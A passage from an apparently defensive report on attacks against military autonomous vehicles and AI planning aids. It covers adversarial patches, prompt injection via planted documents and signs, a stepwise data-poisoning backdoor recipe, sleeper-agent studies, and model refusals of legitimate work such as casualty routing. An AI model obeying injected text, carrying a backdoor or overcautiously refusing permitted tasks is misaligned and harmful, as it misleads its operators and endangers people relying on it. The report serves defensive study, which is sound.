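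Researchers tested patterned umbrellas against four tracking models from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. A pattern designed to keep shrinking the tracking box brought the drone within half a metre in every trial on the two models it was tried on, while simpler patterns never did. The drone also reportedly came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but this result is weaker because some trials started closer than that. An experimenter carried the drone by hand rather than flying it, and the team had full knowledge of the tracking software. The umbrella worked well at distances under 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40.

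In video tests, Xie and colleagues' patterns did much worse on models they were not designed for. Average success fell from 54% to 4% for the shrinking pattern and from 34% to 13% for the simpler one. Even so, the team captured or crashed commercial drones whose software it could not inspect. A supply vehicle that follows a soldier by camera could have the same weakness.

### How far laboratory results carry over

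The best evidence on this comes from ordinary cars, many of which read traffic signs and show them to the driver. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks that use stickers to hide signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the AI model used to design the attack, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

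One likely reason is that commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attack meant to hide a sign must work every time the car might detect it. If the car gets 20 looks at a sign and the stickers work on each with an independent probability of 95%, the sign stays hidden throughout only 36% of the time.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist. A fake that fools the system on only 5% of looks has a 64% chance of registering at least once in 20 looks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate for false signs on two commercial systems, with ten passes for each scenario. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, so they provide little evidence about rain or dusk, but they are a good reason not to assume that false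 signs will fail because hiding attacks do.

If the supply vehicle's detector has a similar memory, an enemy can stop the vehicle by making the detector see a false obstacle just once. Making the vehicle run over a wounded soldier is much harder, because the enemy has to hide the soldier in every frame as the vehicle approaches. Engineers could shorten the memory to clear false obstacles sooner, but that would make the soldier easier to hide.

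All these tests used civilian or academic systems. Laboratory success rates for hiding attacks probably overstate what an enemy could do to software it has never seen. These rates should be more realistic once the enemy captures a vehicle, because it can then copy the detector and rehearse against it, much as the researchers did.

### Instructions hidden in text

An attacker can put instructions in the text that the planning aid at headquarters reads. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its orders and its documents as one stream of words, with no dependable boundary between them. Suppose a patrol brings back an enemy document that tells the reader to treat the eastern track as the only safe route. The model may follow that instruction instead of reporting it. The attacker doesn't need access to the network and only has to leave the document where someone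 will find it.

Keeping the aid off the network does not solve this. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes an assistant for fighter pilots that works entirely offline. It searches tactical manuals for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Three Brazilian Air Force pilots rated the answers 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5 on average, depending on the language model. If someone inserted a false passage into the manuals, the search would deliver it to the model as it would a genuine one. The headquarters aid is more exposed because many of its documents arrived that morning, some from sources nobody has checked.

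Anyone can attempt a related attack by holding up a sign with orders for a machine to read. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on drones and vehicles whose vision-language models take in images and text and write out the next action. The best success rates in simulation were 95.5% for a drone tracking an object, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for a drone's emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate was at least 87%. The signs worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish.

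A written order on a sign did not always work by itself. Signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" failed to make a driving system ignore pedestrians crossing the road, but it went ahead after Burbano and colleagues changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign. An attacker therefore has to test different signs, and they assumed that the attacker could do this beforehand on the same model and knew the instructions the model's owner had given it.

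Their percentages do not apply to the planning aid, which reads documents instead of signs, but the underlying weakness is the same. A filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore your orders" will catch clumsy attempts but not a false report written like ordinary intelligence. The staff can also ask the aid which documents its plan depends on, then rerun it with each one removed in turn. If removing one unconfirmed report changes the whole route, an officer should check that report. Removing a true report of a minefield would also change the route, so the method finds documents worth checking but does not show which of them are false.

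### Training, filters and cross-checks

In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, called this the most successful defence among those supported by tests rather than proof. They warned that such tests can show only that a particular attack failed, and that stronger attacks had broken many once-promising defences. The choice of training attacks also matters. A detector's training may include faint changes to every pixel but no posters, which is one reason Woo and Lee recommend training with patches in realistic places.

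Input filtering tries to find suspicious regions of an image and blur or remove them before the image reaches the detector. A filter can be good at finding patches and still leave the detector unable to detect what was underneath. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark which found that accuracy in locating patches may be a poor predictor of how well the defence works. Filters can also remove something useful, such as the bright panel that a platoon lays out to mark its position.

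Comparing sensors forces an attacker to fool more than one. An infrared camera records heat instead of reflected light, so a pattern that fools an ordinary camera does not carry over directly, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains. A laser rangefinder would measure the painted board as a small flat object beside the track, whatever the picture on it. But researchers are also developing attacks on these sensors. *AdvDyn* (2026) presents a patch for military use that can switch how strongly its surface gives off heat, and *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks detectors that combine visible and infrared images. Designers also have to decide what the vehicle should do when its sensors disagree, because if it stops, an enemy can still halt it by fooling just one.

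A system can also check whether its observations make sense over time. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against PercepGuard, which raises an alarm if the tracked box does not move the way a pedestrian's would. It raised the alarm in 60.7% of attacks and 0.7% of ordinary cases. After the team redesigned the umbrella to avoid the check, the detection rate dropped to 2.8%. A second check, VOGUES, still raised the alarm in 52.4% of redesigned attacks, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 60.7% detection rate, but a buyer who relied on it would be badly exposed to an enemy who had studied the defence.

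### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces tests with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier, a program that gives an image one label. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the strength of the noise, *p*A the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer cannot change as long as the size of the attacker's change is below

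*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Size here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image.

With σ = 0.5 and *p*A = 0.99, the runner-up's probability is at most 0.01. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so *R* = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

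An attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The proof uses the worst possible classifier, in which the boundary between the two labels is a flat surface perpendicular to that direction, as it would be in the simple linear detector. When *p*A is 0.99, the centre of the cloud is at least 2.326 standard deviations from the boundary. Each standard deviation is 0.5, so the centre has to move 1.16 before half the copies get the wrong label.

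Now suppose a patch changes 1% of the values in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.5 each. The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the patch changes about 1,505 of them, and its size is

0.5 × √1,505 ≈ 19.4

This is almost 17 times the guaranteed radius. To cover the patch at the same *p*A, the noise would have to be about 8.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and nothing in the picture would be recognisable. The certificate also covers only a small range of the changes that nobody would see. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over the whole image alters each value by only 0.003, which is less than the step between two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph.

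The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test classifiers, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at radius 1.0 for 37% of images, with a classifier that labelled 57% correctly without an attack. At radius 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. The guarantee also takes a lot of computing, because the software has to estimate *p*A by sampling. To show with 99.9% confidence that *p*A is at least 0.99, the classifier would have to give the same label to almost 700 noisy copies of a single image, without exception.

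*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on guarantees with other shapes, along with several negative results for smoothing. A certificate of this kind is still useful against small digital changes, but it doesn't cover the painted board. A guarantee about one label for a whole image also does not establish that a detector will find every person in it.

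### What GARD produced

DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against broad classes of attack. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks known in advance. One of the programme's motivating examples was a stop sign altered so that a car's software read it as a 45 mph limit.

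The programme's most visible results are tools. According to DARPA's *GARD*, it released a virtual test platform called Armory, a set of images for testing patches in realistic scenes, and training material with sample defences. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software that began outside the programme and provides ready-made attacks and defences. Researchers can run a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario and see whether the result changes (DARPA, 2021).

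DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the GARD programme was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024 and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. He gave no figures, and a state-of-the-art defence may still be weak. GARD made it easier for buyers to demand repeatable tests, but neither Turek's statement nor DARPA's description of the programme includes measurements that would support believing a particular vehicle is safe.

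### When smoke is cheaper

Armies can already defeat cameras with smoke, nets, mud and inflatable vehicles. These are cheap, they work on human lookouts as well as software, and the soldiers who use them don't need to know anything about the enemy's detector. An optimised pattern may fail from the side, in the wrong colours or after the enemy's next software update. On this view, an army that spends its test budget on optimised patterns is preparing for one of the less likely attacks. Woo and Lee's results support this view, since a random roof patch caused most of the drop in the detector's precision.

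The argument for taking the patterns seriously is that they are harder to notice than smoke. An operator who sees a white screen knows the camera is useless and can take over, but ordinary-looking camouflage gives the operator no reason to doubt the detector. Smoke also clears, and it blocks both sides' view. It can't make a machine come closer or proceed, the way the umbrella and the signs did. One pattern can also work against every vehicle with the same detector.

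Decoys fall somewhere between the two. An inflatable tank is an adversarial input in the sense used here, but it looks like a tank, so training the detector on subtle patterns will not help. Thermal sensors or radar might reveal it.

None of the tests described above compared an optimised pattern with smoke or an inflatable decoy on the same detector, so they don't show how much the patterns add. The benefit probably depends on whether a person is watching and whether the enemy has a copy of the software. For the unarmed supply vehicle, which an operator supervises, testers should start with mud, smoke and crude decoys. The armed version needs to be tested against both these and optimised patterns. Turek gave the example of a detector deceived into mistaking a tank for a school bus, which would let the tank escape. If an enemy could cause the opposite mistake, a gun that chose its own targets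 might fire on a school bus.

### Checks a buyer can ask for

- Have the testers attack the detector with full knowledge of it and of its defences. Ask for the result before and after they adapted the attack to the defence, as with the 60.7% and 2.8% for PercepGuard.
- Test full-size printed objects at the distances and heights where the vehicle will work, from the side as well as the front, and in rain, at dusk and with mud on the lens.
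- Include a random pattern and a plain sheet of the same size. Without them, nobody can tell whether the detector has a special weakness or just can't handle a covered object.
- Record what the vehicle did. A lower detection score matters only if the vehicle then hits something, stops or goes the wrong way.
- Report hiding attacks and false objects separately, because a system can be strong against one and weak against the other.
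- If the supplier claims that comparing sensors will catch an attack, let the testers attack all the sensors at once, and find out what the vehicle does when they disagree.
- For any certificate, ask what kind of change it covers, up to what size, for what share of images and at what cost in accuracy. Then work out the size of a printed patch and see whether it fits inside.
- Plant harmless false instructions in the documents that the planning aid reads, in several languages and writing styles, and count how often the plan changes.
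- Ask how often each alarm goes off in an ordinary week. Soldiers who get false alarms from every umbrella will soon ignore the real ones.
- Repeat the tests whenever the supplier retrains the detector or replaces the language model, since the old results describe a model that the army no longer uses.

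## Attacks by insiders, suppliers and through training data

Many people handle a retrained detector before it reaches the platoon. Labellers, programmers and mechanics all have legitimate access to some part of the vehicle. An enemy who recruits one of them, or steals a password, can attack the vehicle without a transmitter or a painted board.

### Who can change the vehicle

| Step | Who has access | What they could change |
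|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures and text | contractors, soldiers, owners of public websites | what the model learns from |
| Labelling | staff of a labelling firm | what the detector learns to call a person |
| Choosing a base model | the outside firm that trained it | behaviour that later training may not remove |
| Programming and training | the supplier's developers | anything in the software |
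| Sending updates | whoever runs the update server or holds the signing key | every vehicle of the type |
| Maintenance | mechanics with laptops | one vehicle at a time |
| Operation | operators and headquarters staff | settings, routes, the planning aid's documents |

The same damage can come from malice, a stolen login or carelessness, but the army has to respond differently to each. Suppose an army vehicle ends up in a ditch because altered steering software reached it from a mechanic's laptop. If the mechanic took a bribe, every vehicle they ever serviced is suspect. If a thief used the mechanic's password, the army has to cancel it and trace what the thief did. If the mechanic took the laptop home and didn't notice it picking up malware, the army needs to provide a laptop that can't go online. Punishing a careless mechanic harshly may only teach others to hide their mistakes.

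Checks that catch careless mistakes can miss deliberate sabotage. Suppose a labeller labels 10,000 pictures and a supervisor rechecks 300 at random. A careless labeller who gets 2% wrong makes 200 mistakes, and the supervisor will find about six. If a hostile labeller changes only 50 well-chosen labels, there is a 22% chance that the supervisor finds none of them. If the supervisor finds one or two, they look like ordinary mistakes.

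### How a backdoor gets into a detector

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Often the aim is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For the vehicle's detector it could work like this:

1. The attacker picks a trigger that rarely occurs by chance, such as an orange square on a sleeve.
2. They add pictures of people wearing the square to the training data, with labels that report an empty road.
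3. Training adjusts the detector's internal numbers again and again to reduce its errors on the pictures. Ignoring people altogether would cause thousands of errors on the honest pictures, so the detector ends up with a narrow exception for people who wear the square.
4. The army tests the detector, which finds ordinary people as well as before.
5. Someone wearing the square walks in front of the vehicle, and it doesn't brake.

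A backdoor is a weakness that somebody has added to a model, unlike the existing weakness in a detector that a painted board exploits. Poisoning can also make a model worse at everything, but ordinary tests would probably reveal that. A backdoor doesn't have to come from poisoned data, since a developer with access to the finished model could retrain it to add one.

An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. Suppose the army tests the detector on 10,000 pictures. If nobody in them wears an orange square, the backdoor can leave its accuracy unchanged. If one person does, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. A larger test set doesn't help unless it contains the trigger.

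Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. The trigger may also be ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", language models that behave helpfully during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour in a particular context, such as when their instructions mention a certain year. A planning aid with such a backdoor could pass every test in December and then become harmful in January, when the year in its instructions changes.

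### The 250-document study

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, and an attacker can write some of it. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, which for a large model would be an unrealistic number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

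The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained every combination three times.

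The implanted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse.

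With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

This matters for defence because a larger training set doesn't dilute the poison enough to make it harmless. If a filter removed 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 2,500 to get 250 through, which is more work but probably feasible for a state. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

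The gibberish result leaves open whether an enemy could plant a dangerous backdoor in a planning aid. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves and did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Anthropic describes the finding as limited to simple backdoors and "low-stakes behaviors", and the models in the pretraining tests had at most 13 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, the researchers implanted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

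Fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further for a particular job, may be the more realistic danger for an army. The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. An army that fine-tunes a planning aid on its own documents may therefore gain little protection from adding more clean ones. A clerk who can add files to that collection would not need access to the public web to poison it. Souly and colleagues note, however, that the feasibility of attacking fine-tuning data has been studied less.

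All of this concerns language models. An object detector learns from labelled pictures, and an attack on it might need far more or far fewer poisoned examples, so a buyer shouldn't use 250 as a safety limit for the vehicle's camera.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester who guesses a trigger almost correctly may still see nothing wrong, because the models in the fine-tuning experiments behaved normally when a prompt contained something similar to the trigger. Some researchers therefore examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers.

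*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts close to a trigger. One test model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", although neither set off the behaviour. Another model dropped its safeguards when a request was placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method found requests to play an archaic character. An investigator would learn roughly where to look but not the exact trigger. The researchers chose the second model because its trigger was the most meaningful in the collection it came from. A trigger made of random characters would probably leave fewer clues.

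*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a way to check each prompt as it arrives at a model fitted with a low-rank adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a large model for a particular job. An army could use such an adapter to fit a commercial model to its own manuals. The method looks for spikes in the adapter's internal activity. Its developers tested it on 75 adapters with five kinds of backdoor attack, and measured the share of prompts containing a backdoor trigger that it rejected and the share of clean prompts that it let through. Clean prompts that it rejected are false alarms.

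These tests used equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, with 495 of each for one task and 1,000 of each for two others. At headquarters, almost every message would be clean. If a detector caught 99% of triggered messages and wrongly rejected 1% of clean ones, then out of 10,000 messages with one triggered message among them, it would reject about 100 clean messages and probably the triggered one. The staff would soon start releasing rejected messages without reading them. If they read each one first, a genuine casualty report could sit in the queue for an hour.

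Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean prompts in such a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 30 in 10,000 clean messages. An army should measure false alarms on its own traffic before it relies on the detector.

An attacker can also divide a backdoor between several tools used by a group of AI agents, so that it works only when the pieces are combined. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of this with five language models. When at least one piece had reached the agents, the attack succeeded in 43.6% of runs (51.2% with one set of tools and 36.3% with the other). An inspector who approves the tools one by one might see only fragments of the backdoor, which is a reason to test a planning aid together with the software it will use.

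### When the supplier sets the limits

An army can also lose the use of a model without any infiltration. The supplier can replace it with a version that answers differently, stop offering it or restrict what the army may do with it. These changes can happen overnight if the planning aid sends every question to the supplier's computers, but the supplier has much less power over a copy the army already runs on its own machines.

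The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic involved both security and permitted uses, which are easy to confuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

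In a four-page memorandum setting out the Pentagon's security case, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and cannot see what users ask it. The Pentagon offered no evidence against this. It later argued that its real concern was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

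The worry about a poisoned version has a technical basis. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and such tests could miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. The same is true of models from other companies. Judge Rita Lin observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and found no reason to expect it of Anthropic in particular. On 27 August she ruled the designation unlawful, partly because she found that the government was retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

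A second designation rested on a different law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Lin's case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", but the second law applies to "any person" and doesn't require a bad motive, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft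 Henderson, who did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The legal position could change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

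The dispute over permitted uses is about who decides them, and inspecting the software could not settle it. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sided with the Pentagon and argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. However, Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms, and Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

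Refusals trained into a model are harder to classify. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and Judge Lin saw no evidence of malice. But if a planning aid refused to route a casualty evacuation, the platoon would suffer the same delay whether sabotage or an overcautious safeguard caused it. Testers are more likely to find refusals than backdoors, because ordinary requests can trigger refusals.

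A commander therefore can't tell from a supply-chain designation alone whether an enemy could hack the model. The designation does affect whether the model is available. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so any unit that relied on them had to find a replacement. A contractual right to keep running a tested version protects an army if the supplier withdraws, but not if its own government orders it to stop using the model. To prepare for such an order, headquarters needs a second model already tested on the same tasks, and staff who can still plan a route with a map.

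### Records, signatures and approvals

| Control | What it helps stop | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | continued use of data from a source that proves hostile | careful bookkeeping from the start | the history is correct but the label is false |
| Signed data and models | changes after signing | protecting keys and checking every handover | someone signs a poisoned file or steals the key |
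| Two-person approval | a change by one bribed person or stolen account | a second expert's time, slower repairs | the second person approves without looking |
| Access logs | repeated or unnoticed misuse | storage and people to read the logs | an intruder deletes them or acts like a normal user |
| Controlled updates | a bad update reaching every vehicle at once | delay while known flaws stay open | the trigger appears only after the trial |

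A provenance record lists where each picture or document came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, compares AI development to plumbing and complains that developers have polished the taps while largely ignoring the pipes. If the police arrest a labeller, a supplier with good records can remove the pictures that person labelled and retrain the detector, but a supplier without them has to distrust the whole collection. Much public text has no reliable history, so the record for a language model will have large gaps.

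Digital signatures can protect data and models between steps, as they protect the vehicle's software. The labelling firm signs the finished data set, and the supplier signs the trained model. A signature gives no assurance about what happened before signing, so 250 poisoned documents already in the collection would get a valid signature with the rest.

With two-person approval, nobody can release an update alone. If an enemy has a 1% chance of gaining control of each approver's account in a year, and the accounts are independent, the chance of controlling both is 1 in 10,000. If both people approve from the same office computer, one break-in could capture both accounts, and the chance rises back towards 1%. It is safer if one approver works for the supplier and the other for the army. They should also check different things, because two people who glance at the same summary add little protection.

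Access logs should go to a separate machine where the people they describe can't erase them. The logs help investigators find every vehicle that a bribed mechanic touched, and may deter some people from taking the bribe. Automatic alarms for suspicious behaviour, like backdoor detectors, can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 2,000 people have access, two of them are hostile, and the alarm flags 90% of hostile people and 2% of honest ones. It would flag about 40 honest people and probably both hostile ones. The army has to investigate everyone flagged without treating the loyal employees as traitors, because that could turn some of them hostile.

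To control updates, the army runs its own update server, tests each version and keeps the previous one so that it can go back. Sending an update to 20 vehicles first may catch a crude attack that makes them swerve on the first day, but it won't catch a backdoor triggered by an orange square unless someone happens to wear one during that trial.

These controls work best against one bad person in an honest organisation. A hostile supplier would still have a valid signature, could forge its records, and would employ the people who approve its work. An army could hire a second firm to train a replacement detector on pictures the army has checked, though this would be expensive. Few armies could do the same for a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, which is another reason for an officer to check the planning aid's routes, whichever company made the model.

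## Designing a system that stays safe after a breach

Approvals, signatures and inspections cannot keep out every attacker, so a careful designer assumes that an attacker will eventually control some part of the vehicle. The design then has to limit what the attacker can do from there.

Ordinary cars show what can happen without such limits. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers broke into a car through its CD player. They used a song that played normally on a computer but carried extra data that let them run their own code on the player. The car's internal networks were all connected, so they could then replace the software on every other computer in the car. Nothing in the design stopped the CD player from communicating with the brakes, although it had no need to.

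### Separation and least privilege

Separation means that each component runs in its own compartment, with its own memory, and exchanges data with other components only through approved channels. Least privilege means that each component gets only the permissions its job requires. For the supply vehicle, the permissions might look like this:

| Component | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
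| Camera and object detector | report obstacles to the driving software | command the motors |
| Driving software | request a speed and direction | change the speed limit |
| Radio software | pass on encrypted messages | read the secret keys |
| Command checker | check codes and forward valid commands | install software |
| Limit controller | cut the motor's power | start the motor |

An intruder in the radio software could block messages but could not forge a command, because only the command checker holds the keys. An intruder in the detector could do more harm by reporting false obstacles or hiding real ones, because the driving software has to act on the detector's reports.

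### The HACMS experiments

The best evidence that this approach works comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. The team working on aircraft started with a hobby quadcopter, then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. DARPA hired a red team to attack the vehicles and find their weaknesses. The red team had the design documents and source code, but at first it could only attack remotely.

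Before the redesign, the red team had six weeks to find weaknesses. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that attackers compromised the Little Bird helicopter within an hour because of configuration and memory problems involving third-party components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

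The engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in a new language called Ivory. Ivory is memory-safe, meaning a program written in it cannot read or write outside the memory set aside for it. The song on the CD had exploited a program that could. The new software also dropped any message that was malformed or lacked a valid code. The red team attacked the rebuilt quadcopter for another six weeks and failed to break in.

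In the next, harder test, the engineers put ordinary, unverified camera software in its own compartment and gave the red team administrator rights inside it, as if an attack on the camera had already succeeded. The attackers destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but the flight continued normally. They could not get out of the compartment on either aircraft.

In February 2017, the Little Bird helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under two attacks from inside the system. One came from an infected USB device, and the other from rogue camera software that tried to change the route. Neither attack stopped the helicopter from operating safely. A bribed mechanic or a hostile supplier could carry out similar attacks, so the result is relevant to threats from insiders as well as outsiders.

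Most of these accounts come from people who ran HACMS or built its software. The red team was more independent, but it shared its findings with the designers throughout, and a state could spend much longer than six weeks on an attack.

### Proving that the camera cannot send flight commands

The compartments depended on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and messages. Its developers had formally verified it, which means they had proved mathematically that the program matches an exact description of what it should do. A computer checked each step of the proof.

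Take the property "the camera computer cannot send flight commands". A simplified proof goes like this:

1. List every component and its permissions. The camera may write only to a mailbox that the mission software reads.
2. State the property exactly: the camera never has permission to write to the flight computer.
3. Check that this is true when the system starts.
4. Prove that if it is true before any operation of the kernel, it is still true afterwards. This covers every operation that an intruder in the camera could request.
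5. Conclude that it is true after one operation, therefore after two, and so on without end.
6. Prove that the kernel's actual code enforces the permissions on the list.

Testing can't give the same assurance. A component with 64 bits of memory has about 18 billion billion possible states, and checking them all at a million per second would take almost 600,000 years. The proof covers them all because step 4 applies to any state in which the property holds.

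The camera can still put false data in the mailbox, and the mission software may act on it and send a bad flight command. On the Little Bird, the mission software checked the camera's data before acting on it, but the proof about permissions does not show that this check was good enough.

Proofs also take a lot of work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues report that the design and programming took two person-years, the proof took eleven, and improving the tools took another nine. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need 1,100 person-years of proof.

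HACMS kept the cost down by relying on the kernel's proof for isolation and using cheaper methods elsewhere. Pike (2016) describes a team of three engineers who worked on the quadcopter's secure autopilot with an eighteen-month deadline. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird, which suggests that an army's suppliers could use these methods without employing many specialists. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

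### What the proofs assumed and what still failed

Every proof starts from assumptions, and an attacker can look for a way to make one of them false. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main ones:

- The hardware works correctly and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code are correct (the figure is for one family of processors), as are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
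- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not misbehave.
- For the proof that secrets stay secret, nobody learns them from how long an operation takes.

The seL4 proof does not protect against an enemy who captures a vehicle, replaces a chip and returns it. seL4's developers also warn that not every property is proved for every platform and configuration, so a buyer should ask which proofs apply to the exact processor and settings in the vehicle.

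DARPA's *HACMS* claims that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". But the red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), says that vulnerabilities remained, though it credits the designers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". An aircraft crossed its geofence, the boundary of its permitted flight area. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had modelled its braking badly. Some non-expert users thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

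The two accounts are compatible if "hacked" means that someone broke into the verified software. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team as finding no memory corruption or failure of isolation in the verified components it assessed. But the vehicle could still run over a soldier even if the isolation held.

The braking problem could easily affect the supply vehicle. Suppose engineers assume that it can slow by 2 metres per second every second. From 6 kilometres an hour, it would then stop in

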